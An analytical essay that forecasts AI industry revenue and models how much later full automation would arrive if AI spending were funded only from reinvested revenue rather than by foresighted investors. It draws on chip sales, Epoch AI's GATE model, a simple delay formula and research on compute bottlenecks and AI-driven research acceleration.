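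### Chip sales and AI services

Nvidia's sales have also grown faster than the linear projection. For the quarter that ended in late October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, or $463 billion annualised, up 103% in a year. Annualised revenue rose by $78 billion in that quarter, compared with the $20 billion that Erdil had seen. At the current growth rate, it would reach $20 trillion in 5.3 years, in early 2032, which is close to Erdil's original exponential forecast. If growth slowed by 30% with each doubling from now on, it would take about 14 years. The same slowdown starting in April 2025 gave 26 years, so the projected date with this slowdown has moved from about 2051 to about 2040.

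These results look similar to the ones for AI services, but Nvidia's sales aren't AI revenue, and outside finance pays for many of them. Epoch AI, citing Exponential View, puts the whole generative AI market at nearly $200 billion a year, and Nvidia's annualised sales are more than twice that. Nvidia's revenue also grew more slowly than Anthropic's, doubling in a year while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rose twelvefold.

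Applying a wage-based target to chip sales causes two errors that partly cancel out. Chips are only one of the costs of an AI service, so chip revenue should reach $20 trillion a year much later than service revenue does. If a quarter of AI revenue went on Nvidia's chips, the matching target would be $5 trillion, which is 3.4 years away at the current growth rate and 5.6 years away with the slowdown. But investors are now buying chips ahead of AI sales, so chip revenue can reach a given level before AI earns enough to justify it. If investors stopped, Nvidia's revenue could fall while customers paid more for AI than ever. Service revenue is therefore the right series for the revenue-reinvestment rule, despite its messier data.

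### How much revenue would automation bring in?

The $20 trillion target assumes that customers will pay as much for AI as they now pay people, but they may pay far less. Suppose an employee costs $50,000 a year and an AI that does the same job costs $5,000 a year to run. If several companies offer such an AI, competition should push its price towards $5,000. AI could then take over all remote work while bringing in about $2 trillion a year.

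Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made this point in reply to Erdil. He started from AI revenue of about $20 billion a year in 2025, tripling each year, and guessed that AI companies might keep 10% of the value they create. They would then earn $2 trillion a year from remote work worth $20 trillion. Revenue would take 4.2 years to grow a hundredfold to that level, reaching it in late 2029. Greenblatt gave about a 30% chance that growth would stay at least exponential for that long.

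In a related calculation, Greenblatt estimates when AI will account for 20% of US GDP, about $6 trillion. If AI's effect on GDP is ten times its revenue and half the revenue comes from the US, AI companies need $600 billion a year from US customers, up from $10 billion. If revenue triples every year, they reach that in 3.7 years, in early 2029. If the effect is only three to five times revenue, the date is up to about a year later. Greenblatt considers revenue trends a weak forecasting method and mainly concludes from them that timelines of under four years are plausible. Revenue has so far stayed above that trend. Tripling every year from $20 billion in April 2025 gives $104 billion by October 2026, less than OpenAI and Anthropic alone were earning by then.

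The next table starts from their combined $131 billion and the autumn's 2.4-fold growth. Its last row uses the roughly $50 trillion the world pays for all labour, a more suitable target for full automation than remote wages.

| Target for yearly revenue | Years at constant growth | Years with a 30% slowdown per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion (remote work at a tenth of today's wages) | 3.1 | 5.6 |
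| $20 trillion (remote work at today's wages) | 5.7 | 23 |
| $50 trillion (all work at today's wages) | 6.7 | 38 |

The choice of revenue target changes the date by only a few years if growth doesn't slow, but by much more if it does, because the last doublings then take the longest. With the slowdown, revenue takes 23 years to reach $20 trillion, and 17 of those years come after it passes $2 trillion. So Erdil and Greenblatt disagree about the price of AI labour at least as much as about growth rates.

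Erdil's estimate of computing needs is a reason to expect a high price at first. If AI needs as much computing as the brains it replaces, the first systems that can do all remote work may cost about as much as the workers. Under the revenue rule, the revenue target also can't be lower than the cost of running the AI. An industry that takes in $2 trillion a year can't spend the $10 trillion a year on compute that Erdil estimates. Greenblatt's lower target fits the rule only if AI can do the work with much less computing than Erdil estimates, or if chips are much cheaper by then.

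### How revenue forecasts have done

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most were too low, including most revenue forecasts. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even *AI 2027*, which Todd calls especially aggressive, forecast revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $71 billion at the end of that month.

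Todd's median forecast was that the leading labs' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, and Todd says revenue is the one subject on which the forecast may have been too optimistic. That now looks likely, because revenue was $131 billion at the end of October and would have to rise by 72% in two months to reach the forecast. OpenAI's revenue didn't grow in November.

The AI companies also underestimated their own growth. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI budgeted for its revenue to grow about 2.2-fold in 2026, and Anthropic projected fourfold growth or less. The table applies these multiples to annualised revenue at the start of the year, about $21 billion for OpenAI and $9 billion for Anthropic. It also includes the exponential trends Epoch AI fitted to earlier figures, 3.4-fold a year for OpenAI and tenfold for Anthropic.

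| | Company's forecast for the end of 2026 | Fitted trend | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $46 billion | $64 billion by the end of November | $50 billion |
| Anthropic | $36 billion at most | $61 billion by the end of October | $81 billion |

The trend overestimated OpenAI's revenue and underestimated Anthropic's, so the errors partly cancelled in the combined total. This is some reason to trust a projection for the whole industry more than one for a single company. Both errors were larger than would be expected from how well the trends fit past revenue. The OpenAI trend explained 99% of the variation in past revenue, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.3-fold to 3.6-fold growth a year, but Epoch AI warned that such intervals reflect only noise in the data.

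Most of these errors amount to only a few months, because revenue has been growing quickly. The superforecasters' figure was about five months late. Forecasts of AI capabilities missed by more. On FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, Todd expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it had reached 94% by September 2026. None of the revenue forecasts extended more than two years ahead, and $20 trillion is more than seven doublings away, so we can't tell from their record whether growth will slow by 10% or by 30% with each doubling.

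A temporary slowdown is also easy to mistake for a lasting one. In data up to the start of 2026, Epoch AI found weak evidence that Anthropic's growth had slowed after July 2025, to sevenfold a year. A trend with that break fitted the data moderately better than one without it, and implied that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in December 2026. Anthropic then more than tripled its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 and had roughly caught up with OpenAI by the end of March.

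## Calculating how much later full automation comes than under foresight

Dates extrapolated from revenue trends reflect an industry that spends investors' money as well as revenue, so they can't isolate the delay that the revenue-reinvestment rule adds. To measure that delay, a forecaster has to run the rule and a foresight rule in the same model economy and compare the dates of full automation. No published model appears to do this, but a short formula gives a rough answer, and Epoch AI's GATE shows what the foresight case looks like in a full model.

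### What GATE's planner does

The planner in *GATE* divides world output each year among consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware, and research on chips and algorithms. A program starts with a guess and adjusts the whole plan in small steps until no further change raises the value of households' lifetime consumption.

With the default settings, the planner immediately spends about 20% of world output on AI, or nearly $20 trillion a year, while AI still produces little. The $25 trillion mentioned earlier comes from a later article about the same model. Actual spending on compute was about $200 billion a year at the beginning of 2025, when the model starts. Even with modest returns to research, the economy in *GATE* has enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades.

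The planner spends so much because automating sooner is worth so much. If full automation is worth the roughly $50 trillion a year that the world pays for labour, bringing it forward by one year is worth up to $50 trillion. Real investors don't spend like this. Potlogea and Ho suggest several reasons, including fear of regulation or special taxes, doubts about the cost of automating physical work, and conformism. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They don't mention the reason behind the revenue rule, which is that even a convinced investor may be unable to raise the money.

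Two optional settings make the planner more cautious. One is a "wedge" that makes research look less productive than it is, to reflect the fact that a company that pays for a discovery can't keep all the benefits. The planner makes its plan under this mistaken belief and follows it for the whole run. With a wedge of 10, the planner counts only a tenth of each research dollar, yet first-year investment barely changes.

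The other setting adds uncertainty. In Potlogea and Ho's version, the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks. The possible futures look identical up to that 30% mark, so the planner can learn which is true only by buying enough compute to pass it. Together, the two settings cut initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is still far above anything investors have done. Potlogea and Ho report growth rates with these settings on, but no dates for full automation.

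### How far to trust the benchmark

Epoch AI warns in the model's documentation that the results are not its forecasts. They depend on many assumptions, and the numbers are much less reliable than the general pattern. The search for the best plan can also go wrong, so Epoch AI advises anyone who gets a strange result to change the settings slightly and see whether the result still appears.

Critics disagree about whether the model's takeoff is too slow or too fast. Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the model, thought that it effectively ignores AI that does research better or faster than people. Even its 95th percentile preset, a deliberately aggressive scenario, gave a slower takeoff than Greenblatt's median. Sceptics think the takeoff is too fast because the model has no robots, no lag while businesses adopt AI, and no companies with the power to hold back supply.

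An economist who reviewed the paper for Epoch AI liked it but called some of its cost assumptions controversial. The reviewer also wanted to see what happens when taxes, subsidies or races between companies push investment away from the planner's choice. The reviewer thought this could have large effects on timelines. For example, a company may overinvest for a while if it expects the winner to take most of the market.

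The same review points out that if anybody with a good project could finance it, and inventors could collect the full value of their research, a competitive market would produce the same investment as the planner. GATE therefore describes an economy with perfect capital markets, and the pure revenue rule describes one with no lenders or shareholders at all. The delay between them is roughly how much sooner full automation arrives because of capital markets.

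GATE can't simply switch to the revenue rule, because it has no prices and therefore no AI revenue for a company to reinvest. A modeller would first have to decide how much customers pay for each automated task, which is the hardest part of modelling that rule.

### The delay formula

A much simpler economy is enough for a first estimate. Suppose AI capability depends only on this year's spending multiplied by efficiency, which covers both cheaper chips and better algorithms. Full automation comes when this product reaches a fixed level. Efficiency grows at the same continuous rate h under both rules.

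Under foresight, investors see the payoff and raise spending at once to a ceiling, I*. Under the revenue rule, spending starts at I₀ and grows at rate g. If foresight reaches full automation after t years, the required capability, measured against today's efficiency, is

I*·exp(h·t)

The revenue rule gets there D years later, when

I₀·exp(g·(t + D))·exp(h·(t + D)) = I*·exp(h·t)

Taking logarithms and collecting the terms with D gives

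D = (ln(I*/I₀) − g·t) / (g + h)

If the result is negative, D is zero, since revenue-funded spending can't exceed the ceiling either.

In the made-up example used from here on, I₀ is $800 billion a year and I* is $20 trillion, so I*/I₀ is 25. The growth rate g is 0.45, or 57% a year, and full automation comes after three years under foresight. By then, revenue-funded spending has grown to $3.1 trillion, and I* is about 6.5 times that. If efficiency grows 4.2-fold a year, spending and efficiency together grow 6.6-fold, so full automation comes about 1.0 year later under the revenue rule. If efficiency grows only 1.5-fold a year, the combined growth is 2.4-fold and the delay is 2.2 years.

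The faster rate roughly matches chips improving by 45% and algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year. The slower rate is close to the rate from better chips alone. GATE's starting rates, 27.5% for hardware and 70% for software, give a delay of 1.3 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts past algorithmic gains at two- to sixfold a year. With chips improving by 45% a year, that range gives a delay of 0.7 to 1.2 years.

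Slower progress doesn't always mean a longer delay. The delays of 1.0 and 2.2 years share a foresight date but have different targets. In three years, capability under foresight reaches about 1,850 times today's level if progress is 4.2-fold a year, but only 84 times if it is 1.5-fold. If the target is 1,850 times in both cases, foresight takes 10.6 years at the slower rate, and by then the revenue rule has caught up, so the delay is zero.

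### Why the delay can disappear

Revenue-funded spending takes about seven years to grow 25-fold at 57% a year. If reaching full automation takes longer than that under foresight, spending is $20 trillion a year under both rules when full automation arrives. The extra trillions that investors with foresight spent earlier make no difference, because capability in this economy depends only on current spending.

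That result requires companies to reinvest $20 trillion a year, which would take $40 trillion in annual AI revenue if half of it goes on running costs. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so AI revenue would have to equal most of the world's wages before AI could do all the work.

If AI revenue instead can't pass $10 trillion a year before full automation, spending stops growing at $5 trillion, a quarter of the foresight level, and efficiency has to improve fourfold to make up the difference. That takes 1.0 year at the faster rate and 3.4 years at the slower one, even if full automation would take decades under foresight. For the long run, a delay of this size is probably more believable than a delay of zero.

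### Where spending starts and how fast it grows

The $800 billion starting point is close to Goldman Sachs' estimate of AI capital spending in 2026, but other measures differ a good deal. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) cites a projection of more than $700 billion of capital spending by five large cloud companies, about 75% of it (roughly $525 billion) for AI. Gartner (2026) forecasts $2.59 trillion of AI spending of all kinds, over 45% of it on infrastructure. Against a $20 trillion ceiling, the first of these figures gives a delay of 1.2 years at the faster rate of efficiency growth, and Gartner's total gives 0.4 years. However, Gartner's total is a poor match for GATE's ceiling because it includes much more than building AI systems.

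More seriously, a pure revenue rule can't start from any of these figures, because investors and other businesses paid for most of the spending. The generative AI market takes in nearly $200 billion a year. If companies reinvest half of that, I₀ is about $100 billion and I*/I₀ is about 200.

The table gives the delay in years for both starting points, again assuming that full automation takes three years under foresight. The growth rates of 5% and 43% come from the central and most favourable parameter values derived earlier from company accounts. The last row uses the growth rate of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue in autumn 2026.

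| Yearly growth of revenue-funded spending | Start $800 billion, efficiency 4.2-fold | Start $800 billion, efficiency 1.5-fold | Start $100 billion, efficiency 4.2-fold | Start $100 billion, efficiency 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.1 | 6.7 | 3.5 | 11.3 |
| 43% | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| 57% | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| 2.4-fold | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.1 |

The 5% row assumes that revenue per dollar of compute never rises, which looks too pessimistic given Anthropic's growth in 2026. The last row is too optimistic for a pure revenue rule, because outside money paid for much of the compute behind that growth. A strict revenue rule that began today would probably fall between the two. The delay would then be one to three and a half years with fast efficiency growth, but could be anywhere from two years to more than a decade if algorithmic progress stalls.

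### Reasons for foresighted investors to wait

The formula assumes that foresighted investors always jump to the ceiling, but it isn't clear that they should when efficiency grows fast. In the basic example, foresight costs $60 trillion over three years, while the revenue rule costs about $9 trillion over four. Investors would therefore pay an extra $51 trillion to get full automation one year earlier, and that year is worth about $50 trillion at today's wages.

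The jump is much more worthwhile at the slower rate, where foresight costs about $43 trillion more and saves 2.2 years, worth $109 trillion. These sums leave out interest, the value of the chips after full automation, and any growth in output beyond today's wage bill. The last two could easily make spending early the better choice. Still, investors who know that a dollar will buy four times as much next year have a good reason to hold some money back, and a foresight rule that allowed for this would give a delay of less than a year.

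Another optimising model supports the idea that foresight needn't mean constantly high spending. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses a climate-economy model called DICE-AI, in which the best share of output to invest in AI first falls and later rises. The share falls because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas, and rises because automation gradually lets capital do more of the work.

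Uncertainty also shortens the delay. If investors in the simple economy cut their ceiling in the same proportion as GATE's planner, from 24% of output to 15%, full automation under foresight would come 0.3 years later at the faster rate of efficiency growth and 1.2 years later at the slower one. The date under the revenue rule wouldn't change, so the delay would shrink by the same amount.

### Relaxing the other assumptions

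The basic economy leaves out several things that timeline models normally include. The next table changes them one at a time, keeping the $800 billion start, 57% growth and three-year foresight date unless noted otherwise. All results are illustrative.

| Change to the basic economy | Delay, efficiency 4.2-fold | Delay, efficiency 1.5-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| More research money makes efficiency grow faster | 1.7 | 2.5 |
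| The same, and ideas get harder to find | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| AI needs a stock of compute that companies build up over time | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| The same, and fast expansion costs extra | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Outside finance lets spending triple every year | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue-funded spending stops growing | 2.2 | 7.9 |

**Research that depends on spending.** Efficiency improves at different rates under the two rules because progress requires paying researchers and running experiments. In GATE, the growth rate of efficiency is proportional to research spending raised to the power 0.14. Doubling the budget speeds up progress by only 10%, but a 25-fold increase speeds it up by 57%. Foresighted investors get that benefit from the first day, which makes the delay under the reinvestment rule longer.

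The 0.14 is a rough guess. Epoch AI got it by multiplying 0.4, a figure for research effort on the chess program Stockfish, by 0.35, to account for effort rising less than proportionally with spending. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that compute for experiments is a serious bottleneck. If it is, research may respond more strongly to money, and the delay would be longer.

Progress also makes further progress harder. GATE estimates that each tenfold gain in software efficiency roughly halves its later growth rate. The table applies this slowdown to all efficiency, which overstates the effect for chips. The slowdown lengthens the delay because efficiency is growing more slowly by the time the revenue rule closes its remaining gap.

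Greenblatt's objection could matter here too. If progress is very fast once AI takes over research, the important date is when that takeover starts. Suppose this happens after two years under foresight instead of three. In the basic economy, it then happens 1.2 or 2.7 years later under the revenue rule.

Automating all work takes a huge number of chips, which companies accumulate over years, so early spending still matters after revenue-funded spending catches up. If 15% of the stock wears out each year, investors with foresight have 37 times the original stock after three years, while the revenue-funded industry has about four times. Counting accumulated chips therefore lengthens the delay slightly.

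The difference is larger when full automation comes later. If it takes eight years under foresight, the basic formula gives no delay. But by then the revenue-funded industry has been at full spending for only a short time and owns about half as many dollars' worth of chips as the industry with foresight, so it needs another 0.4 or 1.1 years. In GATE, better algorithms improve every chip, while better hardware improves only new purchases, but this hardly changes the delay in this example.

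**The cost of expanding quickly.** Spending $20 trillion on chips next year would push prices above this year's, because factories are full and suppliers need time and money to build more. In GATE, the cost per dollar's worth of hardware rises steeply with the speed of expansion. At the default settings, adding 20% to the world's compute in a year costs $1.78 for each dollar's worth, adding 50% costs $3.75, and doubling the stock costs $10.

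These costs fall mainly on the foresighted investor. In the example, the revenue-funded industry adds hardware equal to 60% of its stock each year. The foresighted investor at first spends 25 times as much but adds only about three times as much hardware. This advantage grows with the hardware stock, but after three years the foresighted investor has 18 times the original compute, compared with 37 times without these costs, and the delay is about a third shorter. GATE's costs are probably too steep, since chip prices relative to performance kept falling in 2025 and 2026 even as purchases surged.

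A simple limit on spending growth shows the effect of slow expansion more clearly. Suppose foresighted investors can at most triple their spending each year, so they need almost three years to reach the ceiling. The table gives the delay in years, again for the basic economy.

| Foresight succeeds after | Immediate jump, efficiency 4.2-fold | Immediate jump, efficiency 1.5-fold | Spending triples yearly, efficiency 4.2-fold | Spending triples yearly, efficiency 1.5-fold |
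|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.5 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 3 years | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 5 years | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 7 years | under 0.1 | 0.1 | under 0.1 | 0.1 |

If foresighted investors can raise spending immediately, the delay is longest when full automation is very near. If spending can only grow at a limited speed, the delay is short when full automation is a year away, because foresighted investors don't have time to get far ahead. It is also short when full automation is seven years away, because spending under the revenue rule has time to catch up. The choice of rule then matters most when full automation is around three years away, or more generally, close to the time when foresighted investors would reach their spending ceiling.

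The lead times discussed earlier slow progress more under the revenue rule than under foresight, because a foresighted investor can order the next data centre before the current one opens. In the formula, lead times reduce g and lengthen the delay, which counteracts the effect of the speed limit.

Money from investors shortens the delay by raising the starting level of spending, its growth rate or both. Suppose revenue alone would pay for $100 billion a year and investors bring the total to $800 billion, with either amount growing 57% a year. The extra money cuts the delay from 2.1 years to 1.0 at the faster rate of efficiency growth, and from 4.6 to 2.2 at the slower one. If investors also let spending triple every year, it reaches the $20 trillion ceiling in just under three years and the delay disappears. The industry is then effectively following a foresight rule, whether or not its investors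 have thought about full automation.

If revenue-funded spending never grows, efficiency has to make up the whole 25-fold difference. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* raises the possibility that the revenue from ever larger models has an upper bound, in which case spending would eventually stop growing. If revenue doesn't cover replacement and spending shrinks at a continuous rate of 0.10 a year, the delay is 2.6 years at the faster rate of efficiency growth and 11.5 years at the slower one. If spending shrinks as fast as efficiency improves, full automation never comes under the revenue rule. Stagnant or shrinking spending would probably slow research too, so efficiency is unlikely to keep growing fast for long while budgets shrink.

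### The closest published model

In *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation can pay for itself. Their model economy has ordinary capital, human workers and "artificial labour", which does people's work but can be bought and accumulated like machines. Workers and the owners of capital and artificial labour all save part of their income. "Breakaway" comes when the owners' savings alone cover the full cost of maintaining the system and automating more tasks.

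In a made-up example, the owners of machines and AI receive $40 trillion a year and save 30% of it, or $12 trillion. If the next stage of automation needs $15 trillion, workers' savings have to supply the other $3 trillion. Automation can then reduce the savings that fund it, because each worker it replaces has less income to save.

The condition resembles the one for a self-sustaining loop under the revenue rule, but it is easier to meet because it counts income from all capital, not just AI revenue. Edhan and Hellman also find that automation can increase the money available for further automation while lowering total output. An AI system that does a job slightly worse than the person it replaces still moves that person's pay to the system's owner, who may reinvest it. This is a reason to expect AI revenue to grow faster than AI's contribution to the economy, at least while there are still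 wages to shift to AI owners.

Breakaway may not last. In a simple version of their model, the cost of a given advance in automation is inversely proportional to the share of tasks that people still do, so the same advance costs ten times as much when 1% of tasks remain as when 10% do. A loop that had funded itself for years could stall just short of full automation unless income from AI rises enough to cover the higher cost or the industry accepts slower progress.

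Edhan and Hellman also include an investor who looks ahead. This investor starts to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful, knowing that wages will later shrink and that suddenly changing the source of funding would be expensive. The paper has both a test for self-financing and an investor with foresight, but uses them to answer different questions. It derives conditions rather than dates, and doesn't calculate how many years self-financing would delay full automation.

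Other published models include only one of the two spending rules. Jafari and colleagues give their company a fixed reinvestment share, and GATE uses the planner. A proper test would add prices to GATE, replace the planner's AI budget with a share of last year's AI revenue, and change nothing else. It would also have to give both rules the same chip supply, because the cost of rapid expansion alone changes the delay by about a third in the examples here.

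## When capability grows without revenue to pay for it

Under the revenue-reinvestment rule, AI improves only as fast as customers pay for it. The rule therefore gives too late a date for full automation if developers can improve their systems without spending more, or if somebody who doesn't need a profit funds the improvements. A forecaster using the rule can also blame slow progress on a lack of revenue when the cause is a shortage of chips, in which case more revenue would mostly raise chip prices.

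### AI that improves its own software

AI that does AI research is probably the most important way around the revenue limit. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

Cunningham and colleagues derive the 15% threshold by calculating how much AI must help research for progress to accelerate without extra researchers or chips. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Algorithms have been tripling in efficiency each year, which by itself adds about seven points. Research effort has also been tripling each year. For AI alone to provide the next tripling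 of research effort, those seven points must make research three times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

The actual gain has been about 9% per point. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 points since February 2025, and 9% compounded 16 times is roughly fourfold. At that rate, seven points make research 1.9 times as productive. People and chips then have to grow about 1.6-fold a year, instead of tripling, for algorithms to keep improving threefold. On these figures, the loop can't sustain itself, but it already replaces much of the growth in spending that research would otherwise need.

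Both percentages could easily be wrong. A survey by the evaluation nonprofit METR found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers, or 2–4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year, which would lower the threshold to about 7%. The average also doesn't show whether the gain per point has risen recently. If the first eight points made research 1.5 times as productive and the next eight brought the total to four times, the recent gain would be 13% per point.

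A modeller can add this loop to the revenue rule with one equation:

a = ρ·x / (1 − 6.5·ρ·u)

In this formula, a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency, and x is the growth rate of the researchers and chips that money buys for research. ρ is the return to research, which is about 1 on Cunningham and colleagues' figures. u is the productivity gain per index point, which is 0.09, and 6.5 converts growth in efficiency into index points. As u approaches 0.15, the denominator approaches zero and growth accelerates instead of staying steady.

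With the central values from company accounts, spending on compute grows by 5% a year, and computing power grows by 52% because chips get cheaper. If compute takes two thirds of the research budget and salaries take the rest, x is about 0.30. Algorithms would then become 1.35 times as efficient each year without AI's help and about twice as efficient with it. The equation assumes that training runs stay the same size, and larger runs would make AI even more helpful.

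Based on past data from three areas of AI, Chan and colleagues also calculate that progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of AI taking over all the research. The calculation assumes no shortage of compute or data, and they think the evidence on both is mixed.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Faster AI research may not increase revenue or bring full automation much closer. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish between narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, and broad capabilities, which make AI useful in the rest of the economy. The research loop requires only the narrow ones. AI could become superhuman at tasks that can be checked quickly and automatically, such as making training code run faster, but stay unreliable at work where feedback is slow or unclear.

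Broad capabilities accelerate only if enough of each algorithmic gain carries over to them. Suppose the feedback loops in research have a combined strength of 1.2, which is above the threshold of one, so algorithmic progress accelerates. Suppose also that each 1% improvement in algorithms makes broad capabilities 0.3% less responsive to the next improvement. The combined strength for broad capabilities is then 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9, which is below the threshold, so their growth slows.

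A model in which capability can grow without matching revenue needs two capability variables: a narrow one that feeds into research, and a broad one that determines revenue and the date of full automation. If AI gets better at research ever faster while revenue per chip stays flat, the acceleration is probably narrow. Anthropic's revenue per chip rose sharply in early 2026, but this is only weak evidence against a purely narrow acceleration, because coding drove much of the growth and code is unusually easy to check.

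Narrow gains may also run out quickly. In a METR test that Cunningham and colleagues describe, AI agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found the first improvements cheaply, but made little progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People paid about $2,500 for each 1% of speedup, and their returns fell much more slowly. The agents' result comes from a single run.

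### Experiments need chips

AI researchers need chips to run on, and someone has to test their ideas. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the need for chips to run them. With a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if AI takes over research tasks and increases its research output per chip, both quickly enough. If AI could do nearly every task but kept needing as many chips to run, the number of chips would limit the number of AI researchers.

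Tadepalli expresses each speed as a return that has to exceed one. The central estimates are 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 for research per chip. Both returns exceed one in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an acceleration. Research per chip has the weaker return in 80% of simulations.

If research per chip improves too slowly to keep research effort growing at its past pace, more chips have to make up the difference. Research effort has been growing at a continuous rate of about 0.86 a year. At the low end of Tadepalli's range, research per chip improves at a continuous rate of only 0.42, so an AI workforce would need 55% more computing power each year to keep up that pace. With central values, the revenue rule would pay for 52% more. Progress would continue at nearly its old pace but wouldn't accelerate.

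Tadepalli leaves out the compute that experiments use. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily research labour can substitute for research compute. The two are good substitutes in their main model, but the elasticity of substitution is close to zero in a version where experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Their data are too limited to show which version is right.

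The table illustrates why the answer matters so much. In it, people and compute start out equally important, and then the number of researchers grows while compute stays the same.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research output with ten times the researchers | Research output with unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 times | No limit |
| 1 | 3.2 times | No limit |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
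| 0 | No change | No change |

In the last row, a million AI researchers make no more progress than the present staff. Better algorithms don't help either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training runs in the same proportion. A modeller who accepts this row's assumption should set u to zero and make x the growth rate of research compute, which makes algorithmic progress depend on revenue again.

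Experiments may not need to be that large. Researchers already predict the results of large training runs from very small ones, and Chan and colleagues think researchers could get better at it. Labs also have far more compute than one training run uses. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel estimated that Anthropic's main training run for Claude Mythos used less than 200 megawatts for about two months. A lab that gave one gigawatt to research could do 30 runs of that size a year.

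Still, research compute seems scarce. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes compute as a limit on progress that may become more important as other bottlenecks disappear. In August, new security rules restricted where OpenAI's researchers could run its Astra model. The compute they used for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. If the researchers had been short of ideas, more of that compute would probably have stayed idle.

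Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. If doubling the researchers alone would hardly help, software progress could do little to get around the revenue limit.

### A larger share of the world's chips

A lab can also grow by taking over chips that others would have used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the AI labs of Meta and SpaceX together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. That is 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation, although the estimates for single labs are often uncertain by a third or more.

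A lab's compute is its share of world compute, θ, times world compute, W, so its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of θ and W. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute quadruples each year while the world total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80% within five. A model that held their share at 20% would predict that much compute about 15 months too late.

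After that, the labs can grow only as fast as total production. Epoch AI calculates that continuing to quadruple computing power each year would require AI capital spending to more than double annually. If chips get 45% more performance per dollar each year, spending would have to grow about 2.8-fold annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $21 trillion in 2030, about a fifth of today's world output. Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly if spending falls short, because even flat spending adds chips for years and the chips keep improving.

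The labs may reach this point well before five years are up. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic would take about 30% of the world's new compute in 2026 and 40–50% in 2027. They can outbid other users because they earn more from each chip. Compute usually rents for $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, while Anthropic has earned as much as $50 million from each megawatt. But Patel thinks the labs would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70% of the world's compute in 2028. Each dollar of revenue would then buy less than half as much compute as it does now.

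Rents help to show whether money or chips are the limit. If AI companies can't afford more compute, owners should have chips to spare and rents should fall. If factories can't make enough, rents should rise. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of AI chips had risen by about 30% that year, which suggests that supply was the tighter limit. To include a supply limit, a modeller can write

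K' = min(s·c·r·K + f·K, S) − d·K

where S is the value, at normal prices, of the chips that factories can deliver in a year. Once buyers want more than S, extra revenue raises prices and leaves compute unchanged. If buyers spend twice as much and factories deliver only 50% more, for example, prices rise by a third.

S can grow, but slowly. Patel expects the world to add 30 gigawatts of AI compute in 2026, 50 in 2027 and about 70 in 2028, so growth in yearly additions would slow from 67% to 40%. One cause is that high demand for chips takes years to reach suppliers far up the supply chain, such as the company that makes mirrors for chip-making machines. Patel also thinks these suppliers would expand faster if someone funded them, so a chip shortage can result partly from too little investment a few years earlier.

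If one company takes a larger share of the world's chips, the largest training run happens sooner, but the total supply doesn't grow. This effect therefore belongs only in the single-company version of the revenue rule.

### Value that nobody pays for

AI developers earn no revenue from the AI they use internally. In August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, or more than $150,000 a year at 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day. The research staff got 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of their own.

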